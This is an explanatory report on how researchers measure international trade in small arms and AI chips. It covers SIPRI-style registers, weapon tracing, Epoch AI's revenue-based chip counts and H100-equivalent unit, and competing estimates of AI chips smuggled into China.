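Governments have reported some small arms transfers to the UN Register since 2003, but the reports are very incomplete. Holtom (2008) analysed the reports for 2003–2006 in *Transparency in Transfers of Small Arms and Light Weapons*. They covered almost a million weapons, 40 exporters and 128 importers, but came from only 50 states, not including China, Russia or the United States. Norway, Spain and Ukraine had published data on their small arms transfers but had not sent it to the UN.

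The Norwegian Initiative on Small Arms Transfers (NISAT) compiled such scattered data, mainly from what governments had published in national reports and reports to international bodies. Its *Small Arms Trade Database* contains 1,389,355 records of transfers between about 250 states and territories from 1962 to 2015. NISAT stopped adding records in October 2017 because it ran out of funding.

*Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann, 2019) uses this database to map the trade in military small arms and their ammunition. Among the 59 countries studied, Germany, Italy and the United States exported the most. The share of possible exporter–importer pairs that traded rose from below 20 per cent in the early 1990s but stayed below 40 per cent in later years. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting rather than more trade.

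NISAT's data also lagged by about two years and covered open governments better than secretive ones. Since most of its records were copies of government figures, the database was mainly useful for comparing declarations. It could show that an importer had reported a sale that the exporter had left out, but it was unlikely to reveal a sale that both had hidden.

The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, used NISAT's data to analyse the trade each year. It estimated transfers at $5.7 billion in 2015. Ammunition made up a major share and was growing fastest. Wezeman considers the Survey's analysis useful for broad patterns but too general and too late for studying a current conflict. The Survey also lost a source it had relied on when NISAT ended.

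### Tracing weapons in conflict zones

Conflict Armament Research starts with weapons found in war zones and traces them back. Its field teams record each weapon's type, serial number and batch number. They then compare these with production and export records that governments provide, and with weapons seen elsewhere, to work out who owned the weapon and when.

In 2015 the organisation reported that weapons from Islamic State stockpiles in Syria included Chinese rifles, ammunition from China, Iran, Russia and Sudan, French or German anti-tank missiles, and weapons from the Iraqi army. The team couldn't establish exactly how each weapon had reached the group, but the mix supported the view that Islamic State relied on captured weapons. SIPRI's database would show none of this, since it excludes captured weapons and most of these types.

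Tracing can also expose diversion, which is how smuggled AI chips reach forbidden buyers too. A journalist photographed Syrian rebels with Swiss-made hand grenades, and a Swiss government investigation found that the grenades came from a lot Switzerland had supplied to the United Arab Emirates in 2004. The Emirates' import declaration could have been accurate when they received the grenades, so only evidence from where the weapons ended up could reveal the diversion.

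The method gives much better evidence about individual weapons than about the size of the trade. Teams see only the weapons they can reach, and the weapons armies leave behind aren't a random sample. Researchers may also fail to identify the latest supplier. A rifle can last for decades and pass through several armies, so its factory marks may give little evidence of who delivered it to the current war.

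SIPRI's researchers use such findings for the weapons their database covers. Wezeman and colleagues cite Conflict Armament Research's study of a North Korean missile found in Ukraine as evidence that Russia was using North Korean arms. A single missile can contradict a claim that Russia received none, but it can't show how many Russia received.

UN panels of experts do similar work where the Security Council has imposed an arms embargo. They can request export records from governments and often have access to the conflict area. But a panel has five members on average, usually including one arms specialist, and governments under investigation sometimes refuse the panel entry or information.

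### Predicting trade that nobody reported

Lebacher and colleagues tried to find missing small arms transfers by identifying pairs of countries that, given the rest of the data, would be expected to trade but had no recorded trade.

Their model starts from the idea that every exporter–importer pair has a hidden tendency to trade. A transfer appears in the data only if that tendency exceeds a threshold, which they set at the smallest transfer recorded that year. They estimated the tendency for all 3,422 ordered pairs among the 59 countries, separately for each year from 1993 to 2014. In simplified form:

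**Tendency of A to export to B = characteristics of the pair + B's exports to A + A's exports to others + B's imports from others + chance**

The researchers estimated a separate weight for each characteristic, including the two countries' GDP, the distance between them, any alliance, and their past trade in small arms and civilian guns. They also used SIPRI's data on major arms. Greater distance strongly reduced trade, and past trade increased it.

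For each pair with no recorded trade, they then calculated the probability that the tendency was above the threshold, and flagged the pair as possible under-reporting if that probability exceeded a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that best separated pairs with recorded transfers from pairs without them.

To test the method, the researchers simulated trade among 20 countries, hid a tenth of all possible transfers at random and repeated this 100 times. In half the runs the method found at least 95 per cent of the hidden transfers, and it never found fewer than 74 per cent. Typically about a quarter of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

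Real data would probably produce more false alarms, because the test generated its artificial trade from the model's own equation and hid transfers at random, which governments don't do. The test also assumed many hidden transfers. Of the 380 pairs, 38 had a hidden transfer and 247 were true zeros. A quarter of the flags were wrong, which means the method flagged about 13 true zeros, or 5 per cent of them. If only 8 transfers had been hidden, the same error rates would produce about 7 correct flags and 14 wrong ones.

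In the real data, the model ranked Russia and Turkey as the countries most central to possible under-reporting. Brazil, Israel, China and several Western European states, including Belgium, Sweden and France, also scored high. The model flagged four country pairs in 21 of the 22 years.

Lebacher and colleagues point out that many of the countries in the flagged pairs are known for secrecy about small arms, which is evidence from outside the model. They also note that many flagged pairs traded large amounts of civilian guns or major arms but had almost no recorded trade in military small arms. This is weaker evidence, because the model already uses civilian gun and major arms trade to predict military sales.

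A flag can also have an innocent explanation. For example, the model has no variable for arms embargoes, and it flagged exports from Belgium to China, although the European Union has restricted arms sales to China since 1989. Lebacher and colleagues do not claim to have found deliberate misreporting. Their method is best suited to choosing which declarations to examine first. An investigator would still need a shipping document, a photograph or a weapon to prove that a transfer took place.

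## Counting AI chips from sales figures and customs records

SIPRI builds its totals from individual arms deals. AI chips are hard to count that way, because companies buy them by the hundred thousand and seldom publish what arrived or when. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the most detailed public count, which estimates the number of chips from a seller's total revenue. Epoch AI has since added estimates of who owns the chips, who uses them and which countries they went to.

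Epoch AI starts from totals, so it has no equivalent of SIPRI's transfer register. It can estimate how many chips Nvidia sold in a quarter, but it can't list the shipments. If a government declared that it had imported 50,000 chips from one supplier, Epoch AI would have no entry to compare with the declaration.

### From revenue to numbers of chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter but does not consistently report how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number in three steps:

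1. It takes Nvidia's revenue from "compute", which covers AI chips, the servers around them and a little software and cloud rental, and assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of it comes from hardware.
2. It splits that revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors.
3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

**Number of chips = hardware revenue × the model's share of it / average price**

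In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell chips, the successors to Hopper chips such as the H100. Epoch estimates that the first widely sold Blackwell chips sold for $33,000 to $42,000 each. At those prices, $11 billion corresponds to 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

Prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Published figures for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some refer to the chip alone and others to its share of a complete server. By one estimate, an eight-chip server costs about 38 per cent more than its chips alone. SIPRI similarly objected to using arms prices because the published price of a deal usually covers more than the weapons. Unreliable prices matter less when counting chips, because they are only used to convert revenue into a count and aren't part of the final unit.

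AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies, reports a single revenue figure for its data center business, which includes ordinary server processors. AMD has said that its AI chips, called Instinct, brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI had to estimate their share of that revenue for 2025. It assumed 25 to 40 per cent for the second quarter, or $0.8–1.3 billion. It estimated the price of the MI325X, one of the main models, at $10,000 to $20,000. If every Instinct chip sold that quarter had been an MI325X, these ranges would imply sales of about 40,000 to 130,000 chips.

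The researchers handle this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from the range for each unknown, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. The unknowns rarely all take extreme values at once, so the interval is narrower than the crude calculation for AMD suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most intervals is roughly twice the lower end.

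### The check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips the company had shipped through October of that year, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI compared its model with his figures:

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8 per cent too high |
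| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15 per cent too low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2 per cent too low |

Huang's slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate chips. Anyone who missed the small print would have concluded that the model's estimate was less than half the true total.

The close match for the total is partly luck, since the two errors offset each other. They offset each other less when measured in computing power, because Blackwell chips are much faster than Hopper chips. Epoch's researchers suspect that they assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell, but they haven't resolved the difference.

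The Hopper figure is also a poor test of the method, because the researchers adjusted their prices in light of Huang's disclosure. He put revenue from the 4 million chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The researchers estimated Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. They kept their count closer to 4 million by assuming higher prices. They later found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed, according to Epoch AI's change log.

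SIPRI has the same problem when it copies a number from a government's report. Epoch doesn't mention a similar adjustment for Blackwell in its published method, so the 15 per cent shortfall is better evidence of how accurate the method is. But it is only one observation, for the company the researchers have the most information about. Nvidia supplied both the revenue and the shipment figures, so the comparison couldn't have exposed a false account of its sales.

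### Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders them from a manufacturer and sells them to Google. Neither company says how many. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue for its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom chips make up 65 to 70 per cent of its AI revenue, which gives $8–8.5 billion. Broadcom's chief executive sits on the board of Meta, the other main customer, so Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was about $987 million. That leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

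TPU prices aren't public either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

**Price = production cost / (1 − profit margin)**

At a margin of 60 per cent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600–5,500 to make, and the median estimate of its price is $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would buy 50 per cent more chips. The split between TPU generations relies heavily on conversations with experts, which outsiders can't check.

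For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI now relies mainly on the company's statement in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch's earlier *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number at 2 to 3 million, with a best estimate of 2.5 million. That estimate assumed that two large data centers, thought to hold about 1.3 million chips, had about half of the total. Epoch thought a Morgan Stanley forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million for 2025 looked too low, but it turned out to be much closer to Amazon's figure.

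The revised model, which Epoch publishes for comparison, still gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. It estimates that the two sites hold about 1 million. If that figure and Amazon's total are both right, the two sites hold more than 70% of all Trainium2 chips, a much larger share than the researchers had assumed. If a government had truthfully declared 1.4 million chips before Amazon's statement, the first estimate would have suggested that it was hiding about a million.

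Epoch AI considers its Nvidia estimates the most reliable and its Amazon estimates the least. Amazon's disclosure has since improved the estimate for Trainium2, but not for the newer Trainium3, which Epoch AI left out for lack of evidence.

For Huawei, they choose between outside analysts, who disagree widely about 2025:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 |
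| Bernstein, a financial analyst | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | No figure | About 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for all Ascend chips | Included in the total |
| Epoch AI's choice | About 200,000 | About 600,000 |

Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis because it published far more detail. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also used imported parts. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval does not include the uncertainty about which source to trust. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000, which is outside the interval.

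The annual report for 2025 from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, lists sales of 117,436 chips, including small chips for devices outside data centers. The researchers estimated sales of the small chips at about 7,200, based on their revenue and their average price the year before. Subtracting those leaves about 110,200 of the company's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. This count is fairly reliable, but the chip's speed is uncertain because published specifications vary.

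The output of chipmakers' suppliers offers another possible check on chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert chip volumes into the memory, packaging capacity and silicon wafers needed to make them. If the counted chips would have needed more memory than the world produced, the count must be too high.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's specified 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored in eight binary digits, which makes it faster but less precise than operations on longer numbers. AI companies now widely use this format to run models, and the major developers also use it for training. Epoch uses the 16-bit speed of chips that don't support 8-bit operations.

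**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed / the H100's peak 8-bit speed)**

For example, Epoch AI estimated sales of Nvidia's older A100 in the third quarter of 2022 by dividing about $2.58 billion of revenue by a price of $12,000, which gave 215,200 chips. An A100 has about 31.5% of the H100's peak speed, so these count as about 67,900 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 90% interval is 165,500–279,500 chips, or 52,200–88,100 H100e. The conversion treats the speed ratio as exact, so all the uncertainty comes from the number of chips.

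SIPRI's TIV solves the same problem for weapons, but its values depend on unpublished judgements by SIPRI's researchers. The H100e is much easier to check because anyone can reproduce it from one published specification, but that specification leaves out much of what determines how useful a chip is.

The H100e unit ignores memory, so the H200, with 141 GB, and the H100, with 80 GB, each count as 1 H100e. It also ignores the speed of the links between chips, although large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. The count doesn't adjust for age either. SIPRI gives used weapons a lower value, but a chip sold in 2022 keeps its full H100e value, and Epoch doesn't subtract chips that their owners have retired. This hardly affects the world total, since most chips are recent, but it matters more for a country that bought many of its chips before export controls cut off the supply.

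Counting chips by price would be worse. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, while an H100 costs more than $20,000, so a Trainium2 would count as at most a fifth of an H100, even though its peak 8-bit speed is about two-thirds as high. Most of the difference arises because Amazon designs the chip itself and pays its suppliers little profit.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative unit, the Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running trained models on tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The choice of unit can change the measured growth by a factor of almost two. It could also change a comparison between countries if one had chips with fast processors but little memory.

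The index is probably a better guide to how many AI agents a country could run, but the H100e is easier to verify and harder for a government to dispute. Both depend on an accurate chip count.

### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the global total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), enough to draw over 10 gigawatts of power before counting servers and cooling. Epoch released that figure on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch now estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. The January figure used Nvidia revenue only up to October, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth. As with SIPRI's data, comparisons should use a single edition.

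These totals exclude consumer graphics cards and several smaller families of AI chips, such as those of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups like Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips amount to less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, partly because it would have heard more about any company selling on AMD's scale. That argument is weak for a government that builds chips in secret, though it is reasonable for American companies that want customers.

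Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. If sales in 2026 reach 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 25 million H100 equivalents and bring the total to about 45 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, and Epoch's count may differ.

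At this rate of growth, two accurate counts made six months apart would differ by about half. Anyone comparing a declaration with a tracker's figure would first have to check that both refer to the same date.

### Placing chips by country

Sales figures don't show which countries the chips went to. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data covers chips that never cross a border and so leave no customs record. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

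The numerical codes that customs officials use to classify goods fit AI chips poorly. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processors and controllers and another for servers, and describes the first as only a proxy for AI chips. World imports under the processor code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion, so most of that trade must have been in other kinds of processor.

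National codes are more detailed but still need interpretation. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper on the US National Bureau of Economic Research website, uses a language model to match ten-digit American customs codes to the products used in AI infrastructure. The result depends on how accurate those matches are, and it covers data center equipment in general.

Many chips also cross borders inside other goods. The United States officially imported $40 billion of chips in 2023, only 3 per cent of world chip imports, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI calculates that the country's net imports must have been about 15 per cent of world production to meet its needs. Most of the chips missing from the official figure were inside finished products. AI chips often travel the same way, in servers. A customs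 record gives the value of the servers, so an analyst has to assume a model and a price to estimate how many chips they contained. The revenue method relies on the same uncertain assumptions.

Goods that pass through several countries can appear in trade statistics more than once. The UN counts Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip shipped from one to the other adds to world exports a second time. Researchers tracking chips have to subtract these re-exports to avoid attributing chips to countries that only passed them on.

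Customs records, like official declarations, come from governments, so they aren't an independent check in the way that a photograph or a company's accounts can be. But the exporting and importing countries usually each record a shipment, and their records can contradict each other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* mentions a case in which China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China. Smuggled goods may appear in one country's records, in neither, or under a false description.

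### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

A tank in a national army's depot is usually in the country that owns and uses it, but an AI chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and run programs for a customer in a third. Epoch has separate data sets for the location, ownership and use of chips, and its location and ownership figures are easy to confuse because some are so similar.

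The United States holds 72 per cent of computing power by location. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. The two percentages are close largely by coincidence, since American companies also own chips in other countries and other owners have chips in the United States.

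The estimates for China differ more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, raises the share to about 8 per cent, fairly close to the 10 per cent from the import data, which cover a longer period. This agreement is encouraging because one figure comes mainly from company accounts and the other from customs records. But customs records don't cover chips made in China, so both figures may depend on the same estimates for Huawei.

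Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the sales estimates among owners using company disclosures and reports of large purchases. Chips that a company rents from a cloud provider count as the provider's, so almost all the chips used by OpenAI and Anthropic are listed under other companies. "China" means buyers based in China, wherever they keep their chips. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may only assemble servers, so chips may be counted as sold weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

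When Epoch AI first published its data on chip owners, the world total was too high by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. The dataset lists the major owners and puts the rest of total sales under "Other". On 15 April 2026, nine days after the launch, Epoch announced that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips when calculating the remainder, so it had counted them under both Oracle and "Other".

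The correction brought the total back into line with the separate sales data. Outsiders could also have found the double counting, since both data sets are public and the mismatch between them was a sign of it. Comparing the data sets catches only bookkeeping errors. It could miss the overestimate of Amazon's chips, because both data sets can contain the same error, and the overestimate came to light only when Amazon published its own figure. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes, so users can see what it corrected and when. It added estimates of smuggled chips on 30 April.

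Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that leading AI developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. The estimates cover companies, so they don't provide a count by country.

A chip's location, owner and user can each be in a different country. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that Oracle cancelled a lease to Tencent, a Chinese technology group, in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern. The lease reportedly covered 100,000 chips for five years at Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia. If it had gone ahead, an import count would have credited the chips to Indonesia and an ownership count would have credited them to Oracle, although Tencent would have been using them.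 An Indonesian declaration of chips on its territory and a Chinese declaration of chips owned by its companies could both have been accurate without showing Tencent's access.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access accounted for more than a third of China's computing power. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that China had procured by any means, while a companion article estimated computing power from what Chinese models need for training and use.

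By November ChinaTalk had a new model and estimated that remote access made up about a fifth of China's supply. It asked readers to treat its numbers as illustrative. Rental contracts are mostly private, and ChinaTalk's evidence on who the tenants are is often indirect. For example, DayOne, which runs two of the largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

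The US government has begun to regulate the use of AI chips as well as their export. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Data centers will have to answer questions about their customers, which could produce official records of who uses the chips. The rule does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centers inside the United States.

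## Estimating the number of smuggled AI chips

Sales figures and customs records usually list a chip under its first declared buyer, so they miss later diversion. China is the main forbidden destination for AI chips, and three organisations have estimated how many were smuggled there.

### What the US controls forbid

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China. According to ChinaTalk, the first rules limited both arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, so Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, until Commerce restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. Commerce restricted it in April 2025 and relented that July, but China then limited H20 imports.

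As of September 2026, the United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips to China and decided case by case on sales of the H20 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The November rule on remote access also requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

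Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on when it moved, because the export rules keep changing. Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there advertise them openly and reporters can count the dealers.

### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the method behind its median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

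The figure combines what Epoch AI calls the diversion and resale estimates. The diversion estimate starts from chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from court documents and the press. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed.

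| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |
| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The prosecutors give a figure only for a few weeks of spring 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers were diverted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the number in the table. The prosecutors also allege that most of the other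 servers went to China, because the buyer could not store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion were diverted.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. According to press reports, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue. In the model, the number smuggled can be anywhere from zero to 50,000.

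Epoch AI also assumes that reports of diversion are about 80 per cent accurate overall. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that investigators and journalists have found:

**Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / detection rate**

A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips is 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed chips is 55,500, and the smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Multiplying that by 80% gives 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

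### How much depends on the detection rate

If the 153,000 H100e stay fixed and only the detection rate changes, the total changes like this:

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |

Varying this assumption alone produces nearly the whole interval. The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for it, but a note in the same report gives 10 to 60 per cent. Using 60 per cent as the upper limit instead of 80 raises the lowest total by a third.

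Epoch AI's researchers did not measure the detection rate for smuggled chips, but were influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. They consider these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a company that has repeatedly diverted chips can also expose its earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 15 per cent or 50 per cent.

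The detection rate may also differ between large and small schemes. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of the alleged total. Dividing that total by 25 per cent means assuming that three chips went undetected for every one in the known cases, which would require several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones. If investigators find most big schemes and few small ones, the true total could be much lower. But some large cases may not be public yet. Commerce had put shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer on hold long before prosecutors made the Supermicro allegations public.

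The model is also sensitive to individual cases. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China, the rough total would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. If the only Supermicro servers to reach China were the $510 million worth that prosecutors specified, it would fall to about 370,000.

### Counting sellers inside China

The resale estimate starts from the number of dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling controlled chips in China and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

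Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It generally assumes that each dealer sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a range from an earlier model. It raised the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban because the Financial Times had reported that a single dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of chips.

**Smuggled chips = dealers × chips per dealer / share of chips sold through dealers**

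The last term is needed because some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 57 to 96 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a median of 82 per cent.

For 2024, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips. The number of dealers and the number of chips per dealer are both near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Before dividing by 0.82, the total would be fewer than 8,000 chips if 38 dealers sold 204 each, and 1.8 million if 150 dealers sold 12,000 each.

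For both years combined, the simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This could be too high if dealers sell to one another, since the same chip would count twice, or if they advertise chips they don't have.

### From 530,000 and 700,000 to 660,000

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate because that estimate includes court cases with specific quantities. A weighted average of the two medians would therefore be below 615,000, but the combined median is 660,000.

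This is because the researchers average the simulated results, not the medians. Suppose each of the two methods were equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million. Each would have a median of 600,000, but the nine equally likely pairs of results would have averages with a median of 750,000, because high results raise an average more than low ones reduce it.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very high result from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary one from the other. The narrowing is justified only if the two methods tend to be wrong for different reasons, but they share some of their evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported for the months of the H20 ban may include some of the servers in the Supermicro case. The interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

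Epoch AI also claims more than its model supports. It says the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, but the model's 90% interval starts at 290,000, which leaves roughly a one in twenty chance that the total is even lower.

### How independent the three estimates are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its estimate ten months before Epoch AI. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. The model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and send some of the chips to China.

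CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversions, with 90% intervals in brackets.

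| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as a full H100. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which are much slower. If ChinaTalk had used Epoch AI's conversion, its total would be about 415,000.

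The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's total contains the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and the sales per dealer. All three rely on many of the same newspaper reports. Epoch AI also thanks the analysts behind the other two estimates for their feedback. If the CNAS range for sales per dealer were three times too high, Epoch AI's resale figure would be too high too, and comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

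The diversion side of Epoch AI's model is more independent of CNAS, but it depends on a handful of cases, and a single case can change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. The analyst then raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. In principle, a new case need not raise the estimated total, because a model that allows for hidden smuggling should already include it. The case may instead mean that authorities detect a larger share of smuggling than the modellers had assumed.

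Two analysts worked independently on ChinaTalk's count of China's chips and its companion estimate of the computing power Chinese models need, and both figures came to about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement strengthens the case for the total but is weak evidence about smuggling. ChinaTalk's interval for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the number of smuggled chips could be twice its estimate, or far lower, without a noticeable mismatch between the two figures.

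Searching records of individual purchases and shipments avoids these models but turns up very few chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a per cent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly.

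### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

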